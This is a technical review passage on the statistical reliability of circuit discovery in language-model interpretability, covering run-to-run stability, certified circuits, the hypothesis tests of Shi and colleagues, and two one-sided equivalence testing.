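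A list of how often each edge appears is more informative than either index. Méloux and colleagues collected 330 circuits from GPT-2 small by varying many settings at once, and only 464 of the 32,491 edges appeared in any of them. The most common edge was in 92% of the circuits, the tenth in 62% and the fiftieth in 49%. The search thus repeatedly found edges from the same small part of the network, but no clear cutoff separated core edges from peripheral ones. Some kinds of edge may be less reliable than others. *Seeing Through Circuits* (2026), a study of vision transformers, found that edges starting at attention heads were disproportionately unstable.

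The variation between runs also gives researchers a baseline for other comparisons. Bayat Makou and colleagues searched for copying circuits on prompts from five frequency bands, from rare tokens to common ones. Circuits from different bands overlapped only partly, but circuits from different draws within one band overlapped hardly any more. The partial overlap between bands is therefore weak evidence that the model copies rare and common tokens in different ways. In the four larger models, the gap in Jaccard similarity was between 0.013 and 0.032, which was still statistically distinguishable from zero. The circuits for rare tokens contained most of the edges in those for common tokens.

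### Different edges, same behaviour

Circuits with different edges may still do the same thing. *CircuitSteer* (2026) found circuits for toxicity and sycophancy in Gemma-2-2B and turned each one into steering vectors, which are added to the model's activations to change its behaviour. The circuits found on two samples of examples had an index of 0.77 for toxicity and 0.58 for sycophancy. The steering vectors were much more alike, with cosine similarities of 0.90 and 0.97, and had nearly the same effect on behaviour. Each vector averages over many features, so the particular edges selected by the search matter little. This kind of instability is acceptable for steering the model, but not for claiming that the model uses particular edges.

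Matching scores are weaker evidence that two circuits do the same thing. Five of the IOI circuits that Méloux and colleagues found in the instruction-tuned Llama model had between 3 and 12 edges, and some had almost no edges in common. When the rest of the model was patched with activations from corrupted prompts, each of the five disagreed with the full model on 69% of prompts, and their KL divergences were the same to two digits. Most likely, none of the circuits had much effect on the output, and the corrupted activations determined it in every case.

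Researchers who have compared behaviour more directly have found real differences. Mahale measured how far circuits from different analytic choices agreed in what they did, and found a Cohen's kappa of 0.015, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is agreement by chance. The circuits were not random, however, since the flip rate among circuits of equal size was 27%, compared with 42% for random circuits of that size.

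*Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) tested circuits on variants of the task they came from. For two variants of an entity-binding task in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the circuits had an index of 0.46. On the second variant, its own circuit was 93% faithful, but the first variant's circuit was only 39% faithful. This 54-point drop is far larger than the bootstrap noise of about 5 points. On the first variant, using the second variant's circuit lowered faithfulness by only 12 points. Testing each circuit on the other's prompts is a better check than the index alone.

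### Reducing the instability

The simplest remedy is to use more prompts. In *Seeing Through Circuits*, stability rose steadily with the size of the dataset. A better scoring method can also help: Wu and colleagues propose CEAP, which gave more stable circuits than EAP-IG at comparable faithfulness. They also advise running a separate search for each prompt template, having found that different templates activate different circuits. A search over a mixture of templates would return a blend of these circuits that depends on the share of each template in the mixture.

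Another approach is to repeat the search on many samples and keep what recurs. Statisticians have long done this to choose the variables in a model. Meinshausen and Bühlmann (2008), in *Stability Selection*, run a selection method on many random subsamples and keep the variables it chooses often enough. Under certain assumptions, they can bound the expected number of variables selected by mistake. *Variable selection with error control* (2011) refines the method by drawing the subsamples in complementary pairs, and points out its close link to bagging, which averages a model over resampled datasets.

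Nikankin, Arad and colleagues (2025) brought a related idea to circuits in *Improving Circuit Faithfulness via Better Edge Selection*, another paper from the BlackboxNLP competition. They noticed that the sign of an edge's EAP-IG score, which indicates whether the edge helps or hurts performance, can change with the sample. Across ten samples, this happened to 9.1% of the edges with non-zero scores for IOI in GPT-2 small. They therefore compute each edge's score on ten bootstrap datasets, form the interval

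$$\mu_e \pm 1.96\,\frac{\sigma_e}{\sqrt{10}},$$

where $\mu_e$ and $\sigma_e$ are the mean and standard deviation of the ten scores, and drop the edge unless the whole interval lies beyond a threshold.

This filter is weaker than an ordinary 95% interval. The standard deviation across bootstrap datasets already estimates the standard error of the score. Dividing it by $\sqrt{10}$ gives the uncertainty about the bootstrap mean instead. More reruns would shrink that uncertainty towards zero without any new data. With a threshold at zero, an edge passes if its mean is 0.62 standard errors from zero. If that mean were the edge's true score, a fresh dataset of the same size would give the opposite sign about 27% of the time, under the usual normal approximation.

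On the validation data, the filter raised CPR, the area under the faithfulness curve, for all six combinations of model and task. For IOI in GPT-2 small, CPR went from 2.93 to 3.19. But CMD, the distance between the curve and perfect faithfulness, got worse for four of the six. Nikankin and colleagues did not measure whether the filtered circuits overlapped more from one sample to the next, so their results don't show that the filter makes circuits more stable.

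### Certified Circuits

Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Circuits*, turn repeated searches into a formal guarantee. Their method works with any discovery algorithm and has four steps:

1. Delete each example from the dataset with probability $p$, independently of the others, and run the search on what is left.
2. Repeat this 1,000 times and count how often each component ends up in the circuit.
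3. Certify a component as "in" if its share of the runs is reliably above a threshold $\tau$, and as "out" if the share of runs without it is. Otherwise, abstain.
4. Build the circuit from the components certified as "in".

"Reliably" refers to a statistical test with a correction for the number of components, so that all the decisions hold together with 99.9% confidence.

The guarantee covers changes to the dataset. Suppose $p$ is 0.6 and $\tau$ is 0.95, and someone replaces one image. In 60% of the runs, the method deletes that image before the search sees it, so the replacement makes no difference. The component's share can therefore fall by at most 40 percentage points, from over 95% to over 55%, which is still a majority. After $r$ insertions, deletions or replacements, at least a fraction $p^r$ of the runs stay the same. The majority is safe as long as $\tau - (1 - p^r) \geq 1/2$, so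 the number of changes that the certificate covers is

$$r = \left\lfloor \frac{\log(1.5 - \tau)}{\log p} \right\rfloor.$$

With $p = 0.6$ and $\tau = 0.95$, $r$ is 1.

Anani and colleagues state that the certified circuit stays exactly the same within this radius, but their proof shows only that the majority decision about each certified component stays the same. If the share of runs that include a component falls from 96% to 60%, the majority decision is unchanged, but a new certification at $\tau = 0.95$ would abstain and the component would drop out of the circuit. A component on which the method had abstained could also enter. Within the radius, the method will not certify a component as "in" on one dataset and "out" on the other, apart from the small permitted error.

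The main experiments use ResNet-101, an image classifier, with 50 images for each of 100 ImageNet classes. Each circuit is a subset of the network's feature channels and is tested with all other channels set to zero. The certified circuits classified 95% of the images correctly with 34% of the channels. The best circuits from a single search reached 83% with 70% of the channels. A plain majority vote over the same 1,000 runs did better than a single search but worse than certification, so the strict threshold accounts for part of the gain. For the class "digital watch", certified channels responded to watch faces and dials, while many of the channels on which the method abstained responded to hands and wrists.

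These accuracies do not measure faithfulness, because the full network classifies only 78% of the images correctly. On ImageNet-A, a set of photographs chosen because image classifiers get them wrong, the network scores 7% and the certified circuits 94%. The circuits therefore disagree with the network on at least 87% of those images. Each circuit is also tested only on images of its own class, so a circuit that labeled every image "crocodile" would get a perfect score on crocodiles. The circuits may be so accurate partly because channels that support other classes were removed.

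Anani and colleagues tested stability beyond what the guarantee covers by repeating the search on differently distributed images of the same classes. Certified circuits usually overlapped more with their originals than ordinary circuits did with theirs, though on one of the four datasets the results varied widely for both methods. They also report a mean Jaccard index of 0.973 across 40 random seeds. The runs used the same images and differed only in the random deletions, so this figure shows that 1,000 deletions are enough to give a stable result on those images, but doesn't show whether new images would give the same circuit.

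In GPT-2 small, the method matched EAP-IG's perfect accuracy on IOI with 13% of the edges instead of 30%, and certified the result against 9 changes to a dataset of 100 prompts. For other tasks, the paper reports radii between 42 and 59, using a deletion probability of 0.99. At that probability, a run keeps one prompt on average, and 37% of runs keep none. An edge could reach a threshold of 85% only if it also counted as present in the empty runs, so these large radii depend on how the software handles a run without data.

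A radius of 1 in a dataset of 50 images also covers far less change than a replication would involve. Another team that collected its own images would replace all 50, and paraphrasing every prompt changes the whole dataset. The certificate does not cover changes to the ablation, metric or scoring method, although such changes produced the nearly disjoint circuits in the study by Méloux and colleagues. It also does not show that the circuit is right. A search may consistently return one of several circuits that fit the model equally well, and a search that ignored its data and always returned the same edges would receive a certificate of any radius.

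## Can a test show that a circuit matches the model and holds the whole mechanism?

A stable circuit can still be wrong, so researchers also have to compare it with the model, and they need a rule for deciding when the match is good enough. Shi and colleagues (NeurIPS 2024) wrote such rules as statistical tests. They wanted to use published circuits to test the circuit hypothesis, the idea that language models implement their capabilities in small subnetworks.

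If a circuit really carries out a task, it should perform as well as the full model, and the rest of the model should be unable to do the task without it. The equivalence test checks the first of these predictions and the independence test checks the second. (The same paper also has a test for unnecessary edges and two looser tests that compare a circuit with random ones.)

### The six circuits

Two of the six circuits come from compiled Tracr models and the other four from trained models:

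| Circuit | Task | Model | Ablation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tracr-R | Reverse a short sequence | Compiled transformer | Zero |
| Tracr-P | Give the share of tokens so far that are x | Compiled transformer | Zero |
| Induction | Continue a repeated sequence ("Vernon Dursley and Petunia Durs" is followed by "ley") | Two layers, attention only | Zero |
| IOI | Name the recipient | GPT-2 small | Resample |
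| Greater-than | Complete a year with a later one | GPT-2 small | Resample |
| Docstring | Name the next argument in a Python docstring | Four layers, attention only | Resample |

Shi and colleagues took the experimental setup from Conmy and colleagues' work on ACDC. The score $s$ is a logit difference for IOI and docstrings, the log probability of the correct token for induction, a difference between two probabilities for greater-than, and the distance from the correct output for the Tracr models.

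A hypothesis test starts from a null hypothesis, which researchers assume to be true unless the data provide strong evidence against it. They compute a statistic from the data and then its p-value, the probability of a result at least as extreme if the null hypothesis is true. If the p-value is below a limit set in advance, here 0.05, they reject the null hypothesis.

### The equivalence test

If the circuit is a good stand-in for the model, each of them should get the better score on about half of the prompts. Write $\Delta$ for the circuit's score minus the model's on a random prompt. The null hypothesis is

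$$H_0: \left|P(\Delta > 0) - \tfrac{1}{2}\right| < \epsilon.$$

Shi and colleagues set the tolerance $\epsilon$ to 0.1, so the circuit may win on anything between 40% and 60% of prompts. If it wins on $k$ of $n$ prompts, the test statistic is $t = |k/n - 1/2|$. The p-value is the probability of a $t$ at least this large when the true win rate is at the edge of the tolerated range:

$$p = \sum_{j:\ |j/n - 1/2| \geq t} \binom{n}{j}\, 0.6^{\,j}\, 0.4^{\,n-j}.$$

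None of the four circuits from trained models passed. The IOI circuit beat the model on 24% of prompts, the docstring circuit on 10%, the greater-than circuit on 7% and the induction circuit on 3%. Shi and colleagues suggest that the circuits may do worse because they contain only a small part of the model.

The equivalence test checks whether a circuit's logit difference is too high about as often as it is too low, and ignores the size of the errors. The IOI circuit's win rate of 24% is therefore compatible with the 87% faithfulness that Wang and colleagues reported. A circuit that recovers 99% of the logit difference on every prompt never wins, and seven prompts are enough to reject it ($p = 0.03$). A circuit whose logit difference is 3 too high on half of the prompts and 3 too low on the other half has a win rate of 50% and passes.

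The win rate also depends on the ablation. The IOI circuit beat the model on more than half of the prompts under the edge ablation that gave it a median score above 100%, but it lost on about three quarters in the setup that Shi and colleagues used.

The test also mishandles exact ties. The Tracr circuits perform identically to their models by design, so $\Delta$ is always zero and the circuit never wins. The null hypothesis as written is false for such a perfect circuit, because its probability of winning is 0 rather than about one half. Shi and colleagues nevertheless say that the null hypothesis is true here and that the test cannot be applied. Even the full model would fail when tested against itself. Counting a tie as half a win would fix this. The paper lists the Tracr circuits as passing, but that result comes from how the models were built, not from the test.

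### The independence test

For the independence test, researchers knock out the circuit and run the rest of the model, called the complement. If the circuit holds the whole mechanism, the complement's score on a prompt should be statistically independent of the full model's score on the same prompt. This independence is the null hypothesis.

Shi and colleagues used the Hilbert-Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC) because an ordinary correlation could miss some kinds of dependence. For example, the correlation could be zero if the complement did well on prompts where the model's score was very high or very low. HSIC compares prompts in pairs. For every pair, it measures how similar the complement's two scores are and how similar the model's two scores are. HSIC is high if prompts with similar complement scores also tend to have similar model scores.

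The similarity measure, called a kernel, is usually a bell curve:

$$K_{ij} = \exp\left(-\frac{(a_i - a_j)^2}{2\rho^2}\right),$$

where $a_i$ is the complement's score on prompt $i$. The bandwidth $\rho$ sets how close two scores must be to count as similar. A second table, $L$, does the same for the model's scores. After subtracting row and column averages from both tables, which gives $\tilde{K}$ and $\tilde{L}$, the usual estimate is

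$$\text{HSIC} = \frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{i,j} \tilde{K}_{ij}\, \tilde{L}_{ij}.$$

To judge whether the value is larger than chance would produce, researchers use a permutation test:

1. Compute HSIC for the real pairs of scores.
2. Shuffle the model's scores among the prompts, which breaks any link with the complement's scores, and compute HSIC again.
3. Repeat the shuffle many times.
4. Take as the p-value the share of shuffles with a higher HSIC than the real data.

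These were the results:

| Circuit | HSIC | p-value | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tracr-R and Tracr-P | 0.000 | 1.000 | Pass |
| Induction | 0.001 | 0.669 | Pass |
| IOI | 0.001 | 0.01 | Fail |
| Docstring | 0.001 | 0.01 | Fail |
| Greater-than | 0.000 | 0.000 | Fail |

The greater-than circuit failed although its HSIC rounds to zero, while the induction circuit passed with a higher value. With enough prompts, even a negligible dependence becomes statistically significant. But a small HSIC doesn't prove that the dependence is weak, because HSIC also varies with the kernel bandwidth and the units of the score. The greater-than score is a difference between probabilities, so it lies between −1 and 1. If the bandwidth is wide compared with that range, all prompts look similar and HSIC is tiny even when the two scores rise and fall together. The choice of kernel also affects how easily the test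 detects a dependence. Xu et al. found in *Learning Representations for Independence Testing* that HSIC tests with an optimised kernel generally detected complicated dependence better than other approaches did.

The Tracr circuits probably passed for a trivial reason. A compiled model solves its task, so its distance from the correct output should be zero on every prompt, apart from rounding. A constant is independent of everything, so any complement would pass the independence test, even one that still contained the true circuit. The Tracr results therefore give little support to the equivalence and independence tests, although Shi and colleagues take them as support.

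The independence test also doesn't measure whether the complement can do the task. A complement with a logit difference of 3.5 on every prompt would do the task almost as well as GPT-2 small and still pass, because its score never varies. A complement that cannot do the task may fail because its score and the model's both depend on something else in the sentence, such as how common the names are. Resample ablation makes this more likely, since the corrupted prompt keeps most of the original sentence.

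Many researchers instead use the completeness score, which is the faithfulness of the complement. In *Query Circuits*, the complements scored uniformly low for every discovery method, although some methods found much better circuits than others. Removing part of a mechanism can be enough to break it, so a low score for the complement does not show that the circuit contains the whole mechanism. The independence test has the same weakness, and a circuit could also pass it just by including a general-purpose part, such as the first MLP layer of GPT-2 small.

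### What a pass means

Researchers hope that both null hypotheses are true: that the circuit and the model are equivalent, and that the complement and the model are independent. A circuit passes a test when the data fail to reject the null hypothesis, so with little data, almost any circuit passes.

Whether a circuit passes the equivalence test depends on the number of prompts as well as its win rate. A circuit that beats the model on 2 of 10 prompts passes (p = 0.18), but one that wins on 20 of 100 fails (p ≈ 0.00002). The IOI circuit, which won on 24% of prompts, would have passed with 6 wins on 25 prompts (p = 0.07). The Tracr-R data consist of only six prompts, the possible orderings of 1, 2 and 3, so a circuit could lose on all of them and still pass (p = 0.051).

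Failing to reject a false null hypothesis is a Type II error, and a test's power is the probability of avoiding one. If a circuit's true win rate is 30%, well outside the tolerated range, the equivalence test rejects the circuit about 33% of the time with 50 prompts, 63% with 100 and 90% with 200. Researchers who want their circuit to pass therefore have a reason to use fewer prompts.

Shi and colleagues acknowledge that they did not study the Type II error of these two tests, which matters only for the circuits that passed. At least for the ablations and scores they used, their findings still hold that none of the four circuits from trained models is equivalent to its model and that three of the four complements are not independent of the model. The induction circuit's pass on independence is much weaker evidence. Its dataset has 40 sequences, and if each counts as one data point, even an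 ordinary correlation test would detect a true correlation 80% of the time only if it were about 0.43 or larger. Shi and colleagues call passing their idealised tests strong evidence for a circuit, but it is strong only if the test has enough power to detect a bad one.

The caption of the paper's main results table can add to the confusion. It defines a tick as a rejected null hypothesis and a cross as a retained one. But the Tracr circuits have ticks for independence with p-values of 1.000, and in the text Shi and colleagues explicitly count a retained null hypothesis as a pass, so the caption must be the wrong way round for that test. They left the same caption in the proceedings version. A reader who follows it would conclude that the compiled circuits had failed and the IOI circuit had passed.

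Shi and colleagues also caution that the tests assume a fixed experimental setup. A p-value accounts for chance in the choice of prompts, but not for the choice of ablation, corrupted prompts or score. They note that circuits are not robust to changes in these choices and warn that researchers could misuse the tests by p-hacking, or trying different analyses until one gives the desired result.

### Two one-sided tests

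To test for equivalence, statisticians usually start from the null hypothesis that the difference is too large, and conclude equivalence only if the data reject it. In *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, Singh (2026) calls this certification, as opposed to detecting a difference.

The standard method is two one-sided tests (TOST). Researchers first declare a margin $m$, the largest difference they would consider unimportant. They then test whether the true difference is above $-m$ and, separately, whether it is below $+m$. If both tests are significant at the 5% level, they can claim equivalence. This amounts to checking that a 90% confidence interval for the difference lies entirely between $-m$ and $+m$.

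The method also works for win rates. The null hypothesis is then that the circuit wins on at most 40% or at least 60% of prompts. The table compares the two tests on the same data, with the same tolerance:

| Number of prompts | Wins needed to pass the test of Shi and colleagues | Wins needed to pass two one-sided tests |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 to 8 | Impossible to pass |
| 100 | 32 to 68 | 49 to 51 |
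| 1,000 | About 375 to 625 | About 425 to 575 |

With more prompts, the range of win rates that passes the first test narrows toward 40% to 60%, and the range that passes the second widens toward it. A circuit with 40 wins in 100 passes the first test and fails the second, so the data are too weak to decide whether it matches the model. The most informative report would give the confidence interval for the win rate next to the tolerated range. For 2 wins in 10, the 90% interval runs from 4% to 51%, so the circuit could be nearly as good as the model or far worse.

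Two one-sided tests can also compare the scores themselves, which takes the size of each error into account and avoids the problem with ties. If the true difference is zero, the number of prompts needed to show equivalence with 80% power is

$$n = \left(\frac{(1.645 + 1.282)\,\sigma}{m}\right)^2,$$

where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the differences between prompts. For faithfulness scores with a standard deviation of 0.4, roughly that of the IOI circuit, a margin of 0.1 takes about 137 prompts and a margin of 0.05 about 548.

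The number of prompts needed rises steeply if the circuit is not quite as good as the model. Suppose its true average is 0.87. No number of prompts could show that it is within 0.1 of the model, because the true difference is 0.13. Showing that it is within 0.2 takes about 200 prompts, but showing that it is within 0.15 takes about 2,470, because that margin is only 0.02 larger than the true difference.

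(Singh uses 0.842 in place of 1.282 in this formula. That would be right if the estimate could miss on only one side. At a true difference of zero it can miss on either side, so the sample sizes in Singh's tables give 60% power rather than the stated 80%, and the correct numbers are about 39% higher.)

### Choosing the margin

The result of an equivalence test depends on the margin, and almost anything can pass if the margin is chosen after seeing the data. Singh examined 16 published claims that a compressed language model was as good as its original, and none came with a numerical margin declared in advance. A circuit claim is similar, since it is also a claim that a reduced version of a network behaves like the whole.

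Researchers can base a margin on variation they already accept as unimportant. *Architecture Determines Observability of Transformers* (2026) used two one-sided tests to compare two kinds of probe, small predictors that read a model's activations. The study had already treated small differences between the best layers as negligible, and it set the margin at twice that tolerance. Circuit researchers could likewise base a margin on how much their results differ between two random halves of their prompts, or between two equally reasonable sets of corrupted prompts.

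It is also possible to report the result without fixing a margin. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026), which measures what language models can report about their own computation, gives the smallest margin at which both tests would succeed. For a circuit, this is

$$|\bar{f} - 1| + 1.645\,SE,$$

where $\bar{f}$ is the average faithfulness and $SE$ its standard error. If the average is 0.97 with a standard error of 0.01, the data support equivalence within 0.046. Readers can then decide for themselves whether that is close enough. The study had more than eleven thousand paired trials, so an ordinary test would have found even trivial effects significant.

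It is also useful to know the smallest difference that a study could have detected. *LLM Interpretability with Identifiable Temporal-Instantaneous Representation* (2025) compared how well three methods reconstruct a model's activations. It reports 80% power to detect a shift of 0.00127 or more, and it used two one-sided tests with an equivalence margin of 0.001. These tests showed equivalence, which an ordinary test that found no difference would not have done, because the detectable shift was larger than the margin.

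Equivalent averages can also hide disagreement on individual prompts, as with the IOI circuit. Singh gives an example of two compressed versions of the same model whose accuracy on 1,000 mathematics questions differed by only 0.58 percentage points. On 17.7% of the questions, one was right and the other wrong. In a larger collection of public results, 145 comparisons between a compressed model and its original showed exactly equal accuracy, but in 128 of them the two models got different questions right. Singh recommends reporting this disagreement next to the difference in averages. For a circuit, researchers could report how often its top answer differs from the model's. They could also test whether the average absolute difference per prompt is below a margin, which stops errors in opposite directions from cancelling.

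### Reversing the tests for circuits

Asiaee's rule in *Certified Interventional Fidelity* for certifying a recovery of at least 0.90 already applies the stricter logic to circuits. The null hypothesis is in effect that recovery is below 0.90, and a study with too little data cannot certify anything. But equivalence also requires an upper limit, and the rule has only a lower one. Because of clipping, it cannot reject a circuit for exceeding the model.

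Reversing the independence test is harder. No finite sample can show that two scores are exactly independent, so researchers would have to declare how much dependence they would accept, and HSIC has no natural scale for this. Testing the complement's performance would be simpler. For example, researchers could claim that the complement recovers less than 10% of the model's logit difference only if the upper end of a confidence interval were below 10%. If the complement really recovers nothing and its scores have a standard deviation of 0.4, about 100 prompts give 80% power. Passing this test would show that the model needs something in the circuit, though the circuit could still be missing parts that do not work on their own.

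Some newer tests also require the data to reject an unfavourable null hypothesis, but they test a different claim. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (October 2026) tests whether a selected set of attention heads has a larger effect than the selection procedure would produce by chance. The null hypothesis is that the two labels within each pair of examples are interchangeable. The test repeats the entire adaptive selection under this assumption, because a search over many heads will usually find some that look good by chance. Rejecting the null hypothesis supports the claim that the heads have a real effect but, as the paper notes, does not show that the set is minimal or that no other set would do as well.

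## Is the circuit better than a random one, and is every part of it needed?

A circuit that falls short of the full model may still do much better than a random part of the same network. Shi and colleagues check this with two looser tests that compare the circuit with random ones. Their test for unnecessary edges compares each edge in the circuit with random edges. All three tests need a reference distribution, the set of random alternatives whose scores are used for comparison.

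### The tail test

The sufficiency test asks whether a circuit is more faithful than random circuits:

1. Measure the circuit's faithfulness. Shi and colleagues use the average squared gap between the circuit's score and the full model's, so lower is better.
2. Build a random circuit. Take a random walk through the graph from the input to the logits, add the edges along the way, and repeat until the circuit has a chosen number of edges.
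3. Measure the random circuit's faithfulness on the same prompts and note whether the candidate did better.
4. Do this for 100 random circuits and count the candidate's wins.
5. Apply a binomial test to the count.

The null hypothesis is that the candidate beats a random circuit at most 90% of the time. If it wins $w$ of the 100 comparisons, the p-value is

$$p = \sum_{j=w}^{100} \binom{100}{j}\, 0.9^{\,j}\, 0.1^{\,100-j}.$$

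This gives 0.058 for 95 wins and 0.024 for 96, so the candidate needs at least 96 wins to pass at the 5% level. With fewer than 29 random circuits, it could not pass even if it won every comparison.

A candidate passes only if the test rejects the null hypothesis, so a small sample makes a circuit less likely to pass, unlike in the equivalence test. A circuit with a true win rate of 95% passes 44% of the time with 100 random circuits and almost always with 1,000. Adding random circuits takes only computing time, but it does not reduce the error from the choice of prompts. All the circuits run on the same prompts, and other prompts could change the win rate itself. Like the equivalence test, this test does not measure the size of each win, so researchers should report the faithfulness scores next to the p-value.

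### Sufficiency

The easiest version of the test compares the circuit with random circuits of the same size. Bayat Makou and colleagues compared each of 75 circuits with 100 random edge sets of the same size, and every circuit beat all of its random sets. *MechRL* (2026), which trains reinforcement learning agents to find circuits, uses a random subgraph of equal size to check that the choice of edges matters and not just their number. This test is easy to pass in a large model, because a small random circuit will almost certainly miss something essential.

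Shi and colleagues made the test harder by enlarging the random circuits. The IOI and greater-than circuits were significantly more faithful than random circuits with 90% of the model's edges, and the docstring and induction circuits were more faithful than random circuits with 30%. On this evidence, all four are far from random subnetworks, although none passed the equivalence test.

A small circuit can beat a random one with 90% of the model because the larger one probably still lacks some of the edges the task needs. If each edge had an independent 90% chance of inclusion, a random circuit would contain all 50 edges of a given circuit only 0.5% of the time. Shi and colleagues reason that, if the circuit hypothesis is true, a random circuit should be as faithful as the candidate exactly when it contains the candidate. They plotted the probability of each event against the size of the random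 circuits, and the curves roughly agreed. They agreed better for the induction circuit than for the docstring circuit, although the two circuits had similar results in the sufficiency test.

For the same reason, the 90% and 30% figures can't be used to rank the circuits by quality. A circuit with more edges is less likely to be contained in a random circuit, so it can outperform larger random circuits just because it has more edges.

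### Partial necessity

The partial necessity test removes circuits instead of running them alone. Its null hypothesis is that knocking out the candidate does more damage than knocking out a random circuit at most 90% of the time. Shi and colleagues drew random circuits of the candidate's size from two sources:

| Source of the random circuits | Induction | IOI | Greater-than | Docstring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
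| The complement | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| The whole model | Pass | Pass | Pass | Fail |

The first version is easier because circuits from the complement contain none of the candidate's edges. A circuit from the whole model may contain some of them, and if every edge in the candidate is essential, cutting one does as much harm as cutting all. Overlap is more likely in the small docstring model than in GPT-2 small, which may explain the one failure. (The table's caption in the paper reads a failure as evidence that the random removal was worse, but a failure shows only that the candidate did not win often enough.)

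When Shi and colleagues enlarged the random circuits, they found an anomaly for IOI and greater-than, where knocking out the entire model did less damage than knocking out the candidate circuit. This happened under resample ablation but not under zero ablation, where the candidate's advantage shrank steadily as the random circuits grew.

The likely reason is that resample ablation of the entire model amounts to running it on the corrupted prompt. For IOI, that prompt contains neither "Mary" nor "John", so the model should give the two names similar logits. If the full model's logit difference is 4 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted one, the squared gap is 16. When researchers knock out only the circuit, the remaining components still receive the original names and may give "John" the higher logit. A logit difference of −1 would give a squared gap of 25.

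In the greater-than task, the corrupted prompt replaces the last two digits of the year with 01. If the original year was 1620, most years after 1601 are still correct answers, so the corrupted run can retain much of the score.

Removing everything did less damage than removing these two circuits, so their success against random circuits is weak evidence that they contain the mechanism. Shi and colleagues conclude that knock-out damage alone is not enough to judge a circuit, particularly under resample ablation.

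### The sampling rule and the difficulty of the test

Researchers can make a test easier or harder by changing the size of the random circuits, their source, or the method of drawing edges. A random walk, for example, picks some edges more often than others. Suppose the components form a line in which each connects to all later ones, and every step of the walk is equally likely to lead to any later component. A given edge out of a component with 10 possible next steps then appears in one of every 110 walks on average, compared with one of every 22,650 for a component with 150 possible next steps, unless that component is the input, where every walk begins.

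Under these assumptions, the edges missing from a random circuit with 90% of the edges would mostly be connections from early components, whose output many later components use. Drawing edges uniformly would spread the missing edges more evenly, so the same IOI circuit might beat random circuits of a different size.

The required win rate also has to depend on how the random circuits are sampled. If a fifth of them contain the whole candidate, those circuits should do about as well as the candidate, and no candidate could be expected to win 90% of the time. Shi and colleagues therefore suggest setting the required win rate no higher than $1 - \eta$, where $\eta$ is the share of random circuits that contain the candidate.

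Comparing a circuit with edges that already look important is a stronger test than comparing it with random edges, most of which would hardly affect the task. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) tested circuits for animacy, the distinction between living and non-living things. It compared the 20 highest-ranked edges with sets of 20 drawn from ranks 21 to 200. In four models, removing the top 20 left a faithfulness of 0.01 to 0.06, while removing the "best" comparison sets, presumably the most damaging ones, left 0.58 to 0.76.

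Controls should also account for the search that selected the candidate. If none of GPT-2 small's 144 heads had any effect, and the errors in measuring them were independent, the largest measured effect would still typically be about 2.6 standard errors above zero. *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (2026) therefore compares the selected heads with random heads and with heads from the same layers, on prompts not used to select them.

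That study also shows why a model's score on a control task must have room to fall. GPT-2 small scored 99.5% on the copying task and 0.0% on the arithmetic task. A head whose removal hurts copying but not arithmetic may seem specific to copying, even though no ablation could have lowered the arithmetic score.

### Testing for unnecessary edges

The minimality test asks whether removing an edge changes the circuit's performance by more than removing a random, presumably irrelevant, edge would. Shi and colleagues define the effect of edge $e$ in circuit $C$ as

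$$\delta(e, C) = \mathbb{E}\,\big|\,s(C(x), y) - s(C_{-e}(x), y)\,\big|,$$

where $C_{-e}$ is the circuit without the edge and $s$ the task score. Unlike Wang and colleagues' minimality criterion, this test needs no search over sets of other heads, but it does need a supply of irrelevant edges. It creates them as follows:

1. Add a random path from the input to the logits to the circuit. The path must bring in at least one new edge.
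2. Pick one of the new edges at random, remove it from the enlarged circuit, and measure the change in the score.
3. Repeat with other paths to build the reference distribution. Shi and colleagues used 10,000 random edges for IOI and greater-than and 1,000 for the other circuits.
4. Remove a real edge from the original circuit, measure the change, and count how many of the reference changes it exceeds.

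The null hypothesis is that the real edge's effect exceeds more than 90% of the reference effects. If the test rejects this, it classifies the edge as unnecessary, and a circuit with even one such edge fails. The two Tracr circuits and the induction circuit passed, while the IOI and greater-than circuits failed.

The paper contradicts itself about whether the docstring circuit is minimal. The main results table and the text report that it passes the test, but the appendix lists only the induction and Tracr circuits as passing, and reports that fewer than half of the docstring circuit's edges differ significantly from the reference distribution. The proceedings version has the same contradiction.

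The test assumes that the added paths are irrelevant, which may be false if the circuit is incomplete. An added path may then restore a useful connection, and its large effect will make the real edges look unimportant by comparison. The test can also mislead when the added paths do almost nothing. Shi and colleagues call the docstring circuit minimal in their main text, but they found that some of its edges could be removed without affecting its faithfulness. They explain that the effects of the added paths were all close to zero, so a real edge could exceed them with a negligible effect.

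To see how much of each circuit was unnecessary, they removed edges one after another, starting with those that had the smallest effects. They could remove about half of the edges from the greater-than circuit and about a fifth from the IOI circuit without losing faithfulness. The IOI circuit's faithfulness did not fall steadily as they removed more edges, which they attribute to complications such as the negative name movers. Because this check removes many edges together, it gives better evidence that a smaller circuit would be enough than testing each edge separately does.

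The reference distribution could also help during a search. ACDC removes edges whose effect is below a threshold that the user has to choose. Shi and colleagues suggest deriving that threshold from the effects of random edges instead of trying many values.

### Bonferroni correction

Testing each edge of a 100-edge circuit takes 100 tests. If every edge were just important enough to meet the 90% requirement, independent tests at the 5% level would have a 99.4% chance of wrongly rejecting at least one. The Bonferroni correction divides the significance level by the number of tests, so each edge is tested at 0.05%. The chance of any false rejection is then at most 5%.

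In most research, correcting for multiple tests makes a positive finding harder to obtain. Here, rejecting the null hypothesis counts against the circuit, so the correction makes the circuit more likely to pass. A larger circuit also gets a more lenient test for each edge, even though it has more chances to include an unnecessary edge.

The size of this effect depends on the number of reference edges:

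| Reference edges | Most wins at which an edge still counts as unnecessary, without correction | With correction for 100 edges |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 84 | 78 |
| 1,000 | 883 | 867 |

With 1,000 or more reference edges, the correction changes little. With 100, an edge that beats only 79 of them would survive.

Researchers who want evidence that an edge is needed can reverse the null hypothesis and presume the edge unnecessary until the data show otherwise. If they then report whichever edges pass, correcting for multiple tests rightly makes it harder for each edge to pass. Claiming that every edge is needed requires no correction, because the claim holds only if every test succeeds.

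### Backup components

The minimality test removes one edge at a time, so redundant parts can mislead it. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), another paper by Méloux and colleagues, has a simple example. An input $X$ is 0 or 1, two nodes $A$ and $B$ each copy it, and the output $Y$ is 1 if either node is 1:

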